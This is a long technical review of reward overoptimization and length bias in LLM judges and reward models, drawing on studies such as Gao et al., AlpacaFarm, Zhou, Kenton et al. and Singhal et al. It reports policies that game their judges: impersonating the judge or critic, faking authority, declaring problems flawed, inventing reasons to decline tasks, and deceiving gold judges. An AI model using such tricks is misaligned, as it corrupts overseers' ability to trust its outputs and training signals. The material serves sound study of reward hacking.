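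The regressional variant arises when a measure equals the goal plus random error. The cases with the highest measurements then tend to have both a high value and a lucky error, so their true value tends to be lower than measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues derive that, when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises linearly with the measured score, with a slope equal to the variance of the goal divided by the combined variance of goal and error. If the two variances are equal, the expected gold score rises by one point for every two points of measured score.

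Under these assumptions the gold score never stops rising. So if it rises steadily but by less than expected from the judge's score, and without excess length, this shows only that the judge is imprecise and supports none of the three conclusions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the shape of the error distribution matters. Optimizing a measure can harm the goal when large discrepancies between the two are common enough, which the paper describes as a long tail. A fall in the gold score therefore rules out mild random error, but not every kind.

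If the error depends on length, as in the judge that scores q + 0.3L, the shortfall comes with excess length. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a worse case of the regressional variant, in which the measure has an additional cause unrelated to the goal. Excess length that appears from the first steps of training is evidence that the judge overvalued length in ordinary comparisons. The first steps are informative because, as Shapira and colleagues show, drift under weak optimization is approximately the feature's covariance with the score across the starting policy's own answers, divided by β. Late in a run, the drift may depend mostly on rare answers.

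In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades in the register, for example, raises them without anyone learning more. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that lengthens its answers without adding information. The answers get longer while the gold measure stays flat, which is the pattern the optimization test is meant to detect.

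Whether padding also shows that the judge erred in ordinary comparisons depends on how common padding was before training. Suppose a judge in the worked example could see only an answer's length. Its best estimate of quality would be 0.1L, which would be right on average for the starting policy's answers. But it would be biased when comparing two answers that differ only in padding. A static probe can detect this bias, but how much the bias distorted the judge's earlier verdicts depends on how often they involved padded answers.

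The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues observed the pattern one would expect from it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. As they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed d(a − cd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. It therefore peaks at d = a/(2c).

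They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal effects. The constant c, which governs the fall, shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, which they take as a sign that larger models are more robust on unfamiliar answers. They also report that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. If the gold measure rises with length and then falls as length keeps growing, that supports the conclusion that the judge errs on unusual answers. The case is stronger if a static probe at ordinary lengths shows no excess credit. Without that probe, a constant bonus for length explains the downturn equally well, as the example with quality 4L − L² shows.

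The adversarial variant involves an agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and expected to see none. Liu, Yu and colleagues later found adversarial answers that misled even their gold-standard model.

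Low-quality answers that score high are the clearest evidence that a judge accepts wrong answers outright. The policy need not intend to deceive, since blind search against the score can find the same weaknesses. Average length and quality don't show whether the judge gave slightly too much credit to many answers or far too much to a few, so researchers have to read these answers individually. They can then cut an answer down to the passage that seems to mislead the judge, and if the score stays high, length was not the cause.

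### Whether an error on unusual answers is a bias

A judge that errs only on the unusual answers that training reaches can reasonably be called biased, because its error is systematic and has a direction, unlike noise. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word this way for wind gauges, which may be "systematically biased downwards" once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Training also makes the unusual answers common. If the trained policy writes 900 words in reply to most questions, a judge that overrates 900-word answers is wrong about most of what it reads.

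The case against calling this bias is that any judge will fail somewhere outside the range of answers it was designed for. If that counts as bias, every judge is biased toward every feature that training can push far enough, and the word no longer separates good judges from bad ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who extrapolates a correct rule for grading answers too far has made a mistake, but it would be odd to say they had favored longer answers all along.

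The two errors may also need different remedies. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of interrupting training k times, over the same total distance, to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. If their fitted constants stay the same each time, the final gold score rises in proportion to log k. All of this improvement comes from the part of the formula that they link to extremal effects. Retraining the reward model does not reduce the loss from regressional effects, so it would not help in the same way with a judge that overvalues length in ordinary comparisons.

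Defining bias as an average over pairs of answers is compatible with both views, because the average depends on which pairs are included. The same judge can have no length bias on the starting policy's answers and a large one on the trained policy's. Calling the error a bias is fair as long as the claim specifies its range, for example that the judge overvalues length beyond about 400 words. The optimization test alone does not justify extending that claim to the ordinary answers the judge compared before training.

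## What can serve as an independent measure of quality

The fourth premise of the optimization test is that the gold measure tracks quality and does not share the suspected bias. Every available measure makes errors of its own, so its score has the same form as the judge's:

g = q + b_g + noise

Over a training run, the average of the gold measure g changes by the change in average quality plus the change in the average of its systematic error, b_g. The drift formula of Shapira and colleagues applies to b_g as well as to length. Under weak optimization, b_g rises on average if it correlates positively with the judge's score across the starting policy's answers. For this test, a gold measure is independent if its systematic errors have no such correlation. Noise in the measure only means researchers need more answers. A gold judge with a different name, or from a different developer, may still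 make the same errors as the training judge.

A gold measure can hide a judge's bias even if it shares only a small part of it. In the earlier worked example, training against the judge that scores q + 0.3L raised quality by 0.140, compared with 0.174 for an unbiased judge at the same KL divergence. Suppose the gold measure scores q + 0.1L, which is a third of the judge's bias. On this measure, the policy trained against the biased judge gains 0.220 and the other policy gains 0.218. Researchers would rate the two judges as equally good, although training against the biased one raised quality by a fifth less.

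### Synthetic gold models

Many later studies follow the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required very many expensive human labels, so they used a gold reward model instead of people, both to label the training data and to score the trained policies.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

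R(d) = d(a − c log d)

where a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/c − 1). The score is back at its starting level at d = exp(a/c), which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The best-of-n curve, d(a − cd), returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the gold score up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

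Later papers found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variance.

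A close fit shows that the gold score behaves regularly, but the score can still be wrong. In the design of Gao and colleagues, the gold model also supplies the training labels. If it scores long answers too highly, its labels mark them as better, the smaller models learn to reward length, and both scores rise as the policy pads its answers. The gap between the two scores measures only how badly the smaller model learned the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup may not transfer to real settings, because reward models are correlated with one another. They also acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. This omission is a serious limitation for a test of a judge's bias, which is meant to detect a mismatch between the judge's preferences and real quality.

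### Human raters, and one annotator in two roles

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of preferences: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from several language models and prompts, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. Each source labeled training data and evaluated the policies trained on it. The researchers flipped a quarter of the pool's training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. With the crowdworkers and with the pool, the policies' win rates against a reference model rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. With GPT-4, the win rates did not fall, which would have led researchers to think they could keep optimizing for much longer than they really could.

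The crowdworkers and the pool also evaluated policies trained on their own preferences, and the decline appeared in both cases. Its absence with GPT-4 therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 overlooked errors it had itself rewarded. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the decline was absent because GPT-4's labels were more consistent. GPT-4 scored 0.10 on their measure of variability and people scored 0.35, and noisier labels produce a worse reward model for the policy to exploit. In all three cases, the evaluation could expose the reward model's mistakes, but not a bias in the preferences themselves.

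The crowdworkers also evaluated a policy trained on GPT-4's labels. They preferred its answers to the reference model's 50% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting policy and 55% for a policy trained on human labels. So at least part of the improvement under GPT-4 was real by human standards. The comparison covers a single stage of training, so human ratings might still have declined later in training.

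Human raters can share an LLM judge's bias toward longer answers. These crowdworkers preferred longer answers, as the simulated annotators did. They even rated the best human-trained policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, above ChatGPT, by 55.1% to 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think this happened because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

Small changes are also hard to detect with human raters. A crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 candidates whose choices best matched their own. Evaluating one model on 805 instructions cost $242 and gave a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so a real gain of one or two points could easily go undetected.

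### A stronger judge

A stronger language model can serve as the independent measure, since it costs less than human raters and isn't subject to fatigue. An experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues shows how this can work and how it can fail. Their "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some of these judges gave a score directly. They trained others first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then with GRPO, which gave more reward the closer a judge's scores were to the gold judge's. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

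Gold scores fell for the policies trained against judges that scored directly. With larger judges, the scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. In these runs, the gold judge exposed the training judge's errors, which is what a gold measure is for.

The gold scores of policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so these judges passed the optimization test. The researchers then read 100 answers from one of the policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it made up reasons to decline the task and vouched for its own answer. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this, but that didn't solve the problem.

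The same policy won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This placed it above Gemini 2.5. Arena-Hard uses different prompts and pairwise comparison, so the deception did not depend on one scoring prompt. However, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so another developer's judge might have noticed the deception.

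Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges only on the gold judge's scores, without its reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained to imitate the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold scores of policies trained against these judges fell, just as they did with judges that scored directly. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Copying the reasoning may also have copied its errors, which would explain why the smaller judge and the gold judge overrated the same answers.

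The gold score can therefore rise when quality does not, and researchers who see it rise have no reason to suspect the training judge of bias. As a precaution, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger gold judge from another model family and tests on prompts unlike those in training. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the gold judge rejects, but this share does not rise if both judges accept the same false claim. It also concedes that the gold judge "is not ground truth".

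### Answers that a program can check

An answer key can serve as an independent measure of quality because an answer's persuasiveness does not affect whether it matches the key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics, with the same model as judge. Zhou used DPO to train the policy to prefer answers the judge had accepted over those it had rejected, and measured accuracy with an answer key that the judge did not see. The policy answered tersely, without extended reasoning, to keep accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that used the answer key as the reward instead, the gap between the judge's approval and accuracy did not widen.

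This gap has a simple form. If the policy is right with probability p, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, then

gap = (1 − p)f − pm

The gap can't exceed 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.09. So any judge will look reliable on a checkable benchmark where the policy already gets nearly every answer right.

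Zhou also found that the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter, on average, after training than before. The judge was badly wrong, and the policy exploited its errors, but not by padding its answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a larger experiment on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward was the share of eight verdicts in which the judge called the answer correct. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the policy could have improved further. When the same policy also acted as a critic and argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held.

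This study also comes close to testing the effect of length directly. In early runs, the researchers put no limit on the critic's output, and the critiques grew much longer and won almost every time. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias toward verbose text, and they then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the policy's accuracy collapsed in runs without a limit. Because the study has an answer key, this is good evidence that something was wrong with the verdicts. But the team gives no measurements from these early runs, and the long critiques may also have won by being emphatic, as some of the short ones did.

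An answer key measures only whether the final answer is correct, so a clearer explanation earns no credit. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy can also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

### Panels of judges from other families

Averaging or voting across several judges removes errors that only one of them makes. Zhou had judges from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, score the same answers before and after training. The Llama and Gemma judges had no part in the training, but they also accepted a larger share of wrong answers afterward.

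| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three at once | 44% | 55% |

If the judges' errors had been unrelated, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training. The actual share was 44%, so their errors already overlapped heavily. Training against one judge produced more answers that all three accepted.

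Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose that the judges largely agree on which answers look plausible, and that each is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Then no voting rule helps against a policy that learns to write plausible answers, as long as an extra vote in favor never turns acceptance into rejection. Training with the panel as the reward supported this. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted many more of them.

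Changing the procedure helped far more than changing the judge. When Zhou told the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told only to recompute the solution. So the same weights can serve as a good or a poor gold measure, depending on the procedure. But the method needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that it can match exactly. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did worse when it committed to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

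Rubrics introduce another way for a panel to fail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A judge, which they call the verifier, marked each criterion as met or not. Their gold measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the panel and the training verifier apply the same rubric to the same answers, any disagreement comes from the verifier, not the rubric.

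The three panel members judged the criteria for which a policy had newly gained credit since the previous check. With the weak GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, were consistent with the panel's verdicts. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

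The researchers then asked the panel to compare the better medical policy with the original model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and the answers had become much longer. The same judges made both comparisons, so the rubric caused the reversal. A gold measure that reuses the training rubric will reward added material wherever the rubric does, even if its judges are accurate.

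The verdicts given without the rubric may also be wrong. The panel members agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as the graders agreed with each other, but that check does not cover overall judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that the panel and the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### Length-adjusted win rates

To adjust a judge's win rates for length, researchers usually fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the models being compared and the difference in length between their answers. They then calculate what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. This adjustment takes little effort and directly targets the suspected bias, so it may seem an ideal gold measure.

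The earlier worked example shows the problem. For each of three judges, the table below shows the trained policy's gain in the judge's score minus the gain predicted from the added length of its answers. The prediction is based on how score rises with length among the starting policy's answers. T again stands for confidence of tone.

| Judge's score | Real gain in quality | Gain in the judge's score | Gain after the adjustment |
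|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.131 |
| q + 0.3L | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.060 |
| q + 0.3T | 0.097 | 0.314 | 0.163 |

The length adjustment removes too much credit from the policies trained against the unbiased and length-biased judges, because part of their real improvement came with the added length. It removes too little from the policy trained against the judge that overvalues a confident tone, because most of that policy's unearned credit has nothing to do with length, so the policy with the smallest real gain looks best.

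Liu and colleagues' results show that an adjustment can do little against a different kind of error. They trained a second policy against a judge that compared pairs of answers, and this policy also learned to deceive. On Arena-Hard, it won more than 95% of comparisons before any adjustment. With the benchmark's style control, which corrects for surface features such as length, it still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. An adjusted win rate can show how much of a result depends on length, but it cannot confirm that the answers improved, because it still relies on the same judge.

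### From mathematics to open-ended questions

The clearest evidence about exploited judges comes from tasks with answer keys, but judges matter most on tasks without them. Some of the evidence should apply to those tasks too, because the policies' tricks were often not mathematical. In the run without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its answers, and did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. A policy could use all of these tricks in an essay, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned similar behavior on ordinary, open-ended prompts.

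The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A mathematics judge decides whether an answer is correct, and it can sometimes work that out itself. A judge of essays weighs completeness, tone and clarity, so added length can raise the score in more ways, some of them deserved. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer. People may have the same difficulty, since Zhou cites earlier work in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators.

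Even within mathematics, answer length did not always change in the same direction. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter. When Zhou repeated it with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the policy exploited the judge in three of five runs. In those runs, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Results from mathematics are therefore good evidence that policies learn to exploit a judge's errors, but not that those errors favor length.

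For open-ended tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. Liu and colleagues used such a judge, and a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to fool it by training against a judge half the policy's size. Evidence from a stronger judge is more convincing when combined with a measure that fails in a different way. Even an open-ended answer usually contains some claims that a researcher can check. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in their policies' answers and found that both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose during training. Longer answers will contain more errors even if their accuracy is unchanged, so the share of claims that are false is a fairer measure than the count.

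## Length growth in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers have studied length growth most closely in RLHF. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF with PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts. The gold measure was labelers' comparisons of the policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the policies still learned to write longer summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, explains that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models "converged to the longest allowable length".

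Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to adjust the labelers' preferences for summary length, as in a length-adjusted win rate. The adjustment lowered the preference for the trained policies over the original summaries by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate the original summaries.

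Some of that third may reflect real quality. Labelers also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the policy improved most on coverage, which usually takes more words. On news articles, which the policy had not seen in training, its summaries averaged 175 characters and 5.25 points out of 7, compared with 127 characters and 4.41 points for the imitation model. An extra 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points for the policy's summaries and 0.38 more for the imitation model's. At those rates, the 48 extra characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gap.

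The reward model still had a length bias compared with the labelers. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits and asked other people to compare the two versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Across all edits, the rates were almost equal, at 84.1% and 82.8%. This static probe found a bias that the training run alone would not have shown, because human ratings rose and the limit on length kept the policy from producing much longer summaries. Under much stronger optimization, labelers came to dislike the summaries, but the length limit makes padding an unlikely explanation.

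### Non-length reward gain

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the reward gained in training comes from length. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets, each with its own reward model. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. From Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the reply written under the worse instruction, such as to be unhelpful, counted as worse.

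They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the policies within each band. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is

NRG = Σ_b w_b · [ r̄_trained(b) − r̄_start(b) ]

where r̄(b) is a policy's average reward in band b and w_b is the share of both policies' answers that fall in that band. If training only replaced short answers with long ones that earn the usual reward for their length, the NRG is zero.

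| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| NRG as a share of the total reward gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The figure for WebGPT is imprecise because few answers from the two policies fell in the same length bands. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

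A low share shows that the reward follows length closely, but this may be because longer answers are better. In the earlier worked example with normally distributed features, the share is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and length among the starting policy's answers. This gives 75% for the unbiased judge and 16% for the judge that scores q + 0.3L. But if quality had a correlation of 0.9 with length, the unbiased judge's share would be only 19%. Like a length-adjusted win rate, the NRG discards any quality that came with the added content.

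The formula also suggests that training relied on length more than the correlations alone would predict. It gives 48% for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 55% for RLCD, all well above the measured shares. Length may have been easier for the policy to change than whatever else raised the reward. The comparison is rough, though, because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations among answers to the same prompt, while their bands mix answers to different prompts.

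### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. The target L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A baseline with no training kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. Simulated annotators from Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaFarm system compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with mean lengths in tokens in brackets.

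| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that did not depend on content reproduced nearly all the improvement from ordinary PPO. A rise in the gold measure is therefore weak evidence that the reward measured quality.

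The annotators' choices depended on more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer than those of the policy trained with the length-only reward, but they won only about half the time. The policies trained without a KL penalty also wrote more and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy lengthens its answers by making them more descriptive. If so, a reward for length can improve the content indirectly. On Stack, however, choosing the longest of eight answers achieved almost the whole gain.

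### Shorter answers with similar win rates

The best evidence that some of the added length was worthless is that policies trained to write shorter answers did about as well as the ordinary PPO policy. In one WebGPT run, the researchers rescaled the rewards using the rewards' running average and standard deviation. The resulting policy averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 for the ordinary policy, and won 49% of the comparisons between them. In another run, they left long answers out of the training updates, and the policy averaged 127 tokens and won 48% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy.

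The reward model scored the ordinary policy's answers, with their extra hundred tokens, above those of the policy with rescaled rewards, but the annotators' choices showed almost no difference between the two. The average score was −0.45 for the starting model, −0.05 for the policy with rescaled rewards and 0.25 for the ordinary policy. So 0.30 of the 0.70 points that ordinary PPO gained matched no visible improvement in the annotators' choices. Any preference for length among the annotators would have favored the ordinary policy, so it can't explain the near tie. With 500 prompts, however, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the longer answers could have been slightly better.

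On RLCD, policies that wrote shorter answers also had lower win rates. A length penalty reduced the average answer to 72 tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO to 44%. The shorter answers may not have caused the drop, because a stronger KL penalty gave a win rate of only 43% even though answers averaged 97 tokens, slightly longer than under ordinary PPO. Both changes may simply have weakened the training.

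The most successful change was balancing the Stack preference data by length. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each difference in length, longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy then wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same method only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

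These results suggest that the reward models, rather than PPO, were the main cause of the growth. In a further run, the researchers trained a policy for harmlessness with a reward model whose scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and the answers did not get longer. This supports the sixth premise of the optimization test, that the reward and not the algorithm lengthened the answers.

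The reward models favored length more strongly than their training data might suggest. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the models made low-confidence predictions on most pairs throughout training. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs on which they became confident, and most of their confident errors favored the longer answer. The researchers infer that the models may have learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs.

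### Implications for LLM judges

This explanation does not apply directly to a prompted LLM judge, which has not learned its preferences from these pairs. A judge may have acquired a preference for length elsewhere, but researchers would have to measure it. The experiments do show that such a preference can lead a policy to more than double the length of its answers.

The main runs also don't meet the test's third premise, because the simulated win rate rose on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may have length biases, and they treat the annotators' verdicts as secondary. If human preference is the standard, the WebGPT labels also justify some credit for length, because people chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time.

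Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers can be more informative. One of their examples shows how hard it is to distinguish length from informativeness. Asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate, the starting model chose paper and plastic cups in a few words. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then used over a hundred words to discuss the options. A judge should score the second answer higher because it is correct, but most of the added words deserve little credit.

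The evidence for a length bias is therefore strongest on WebGPT, where the reward model gave higher scores to answers about a hundred tokens longer, but simulated annotators did not prefer them. On RLCD, no run shows that the policy could have done as well with shorter answers. On Stack, balancing the data produced shorter and better answers, but it also changed what the reward model learned apart from length.

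### Recent measurements

Length still grows in many recent training runs. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO against a reward model, and its answers doubled in length. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared three rewards on open-ended prompts: a reward model, an LLM judge with a rubric and an LLM judge that gave one overall score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used LLM judges to train policies and tested them on legal and financial questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained policies against a reward model on different kinds of prompts, then measured the length of their answers to AlpacaEval's general instructions.

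| Run | Reward | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 1,171 | 2,343 | +100% |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Reward model | 3,792 | 4,207 | +11% |
| Same, Qwen3-4B | Judge with rubric | 3,792 | 4,125 | +9% |
| Same, Qwen3-4B | Judge, overall score | 3,792 | 4,248 | +12% |
| Same, GLM-4.7-Flash | Reward model | 6,571 | 7,199 | +10% |
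| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, legal | LLM judges | about 1,900 | about 4,900 | +158% |
| Same, financial | LLM judges | about 2,400 | about 4,900 | +104% |
| *Where and What to Reward?*, chat prompts | Reward model | 668 | 729 | +9% |
| Same, mathematics prompts | Reward model | 668 | 400 | −40% |

Length mostly increases, as in the 2023 results, including when an LLM judge provides the reward, but the size of the increase varies widely. Some of the smaller increases may understate the change in the answers themselves, because Weng and colleagues count reasoning tokens as well as answer tokens and average over three benchmarks. On creative writing alone, the reward-model run with Qwen3-4B raised the total by 32%.

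Length growth also depends on the training prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training against a reward model made answers shorter with mathematics prompts and longer with chat prompts. Two other mixtures of prompts led to answers of intermediate length, at 528 and 665 tokens. Correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points but did not change the order of the policies, so length explains only a small part of their measured improvement.

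Weng and colleagues' comparison is the most useful for the optimization test because the three Qwen3-4B runs lengthened answers by similar amounts but affected quality differently. They tested the policies on IFBench, where a program can check whether each instruction was followed. The starting model scored 29.2. Training against the reward model lowered this to 26.9, while training against the judges raised it to 33.1 with a rubric and 32.9 without one. With GLM-4.7-Flash, training against the reward model lowered the score from 53.0 to 40.1. On this measure, the reward model fails the optimization test and both judges pass it.

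The result changes with a different gold measure. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing, the policy trained against the reward model improved from 16.5 to 48.2, while the policies trained against the judges reached 28.9 and 23.5. The reward model may be better at recognizing good writing and worse at checking instructions, or GPT-4.1 may share some of the reward model's errors. Weng and colleagues' length-controlled runs kept nearly all of the average gain with about 30% fewer tokens, which means much of the length was unnecessary for these scores.

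When a judge grades with a rubric, the rubric can make answers longer even if the judge has no preference for length. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training raised the share of criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that require something to be present, but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% among those that require errors or other faults to be absent. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a gain of 15.0 percentage points on the first kind of criterion and a loss of 3.2 on the second.

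When answers get longer and worse, the length may not be the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined rubric-trained policies that had begun to give answers less appropriate to the question. One variant's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate, so the paper concluded that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". Researchers who tracked only length could have mistaken it for the underlying problem.

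*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports large increases in answer length. Length grew with every judge on the legal and financial questions, in runs without an effective KL penalty. The cause is unclear because the data cannot distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity or exploitation of the reward. In another run, average length fell from 808 tokens to about one, so training against a judge does not always lengthen answers.

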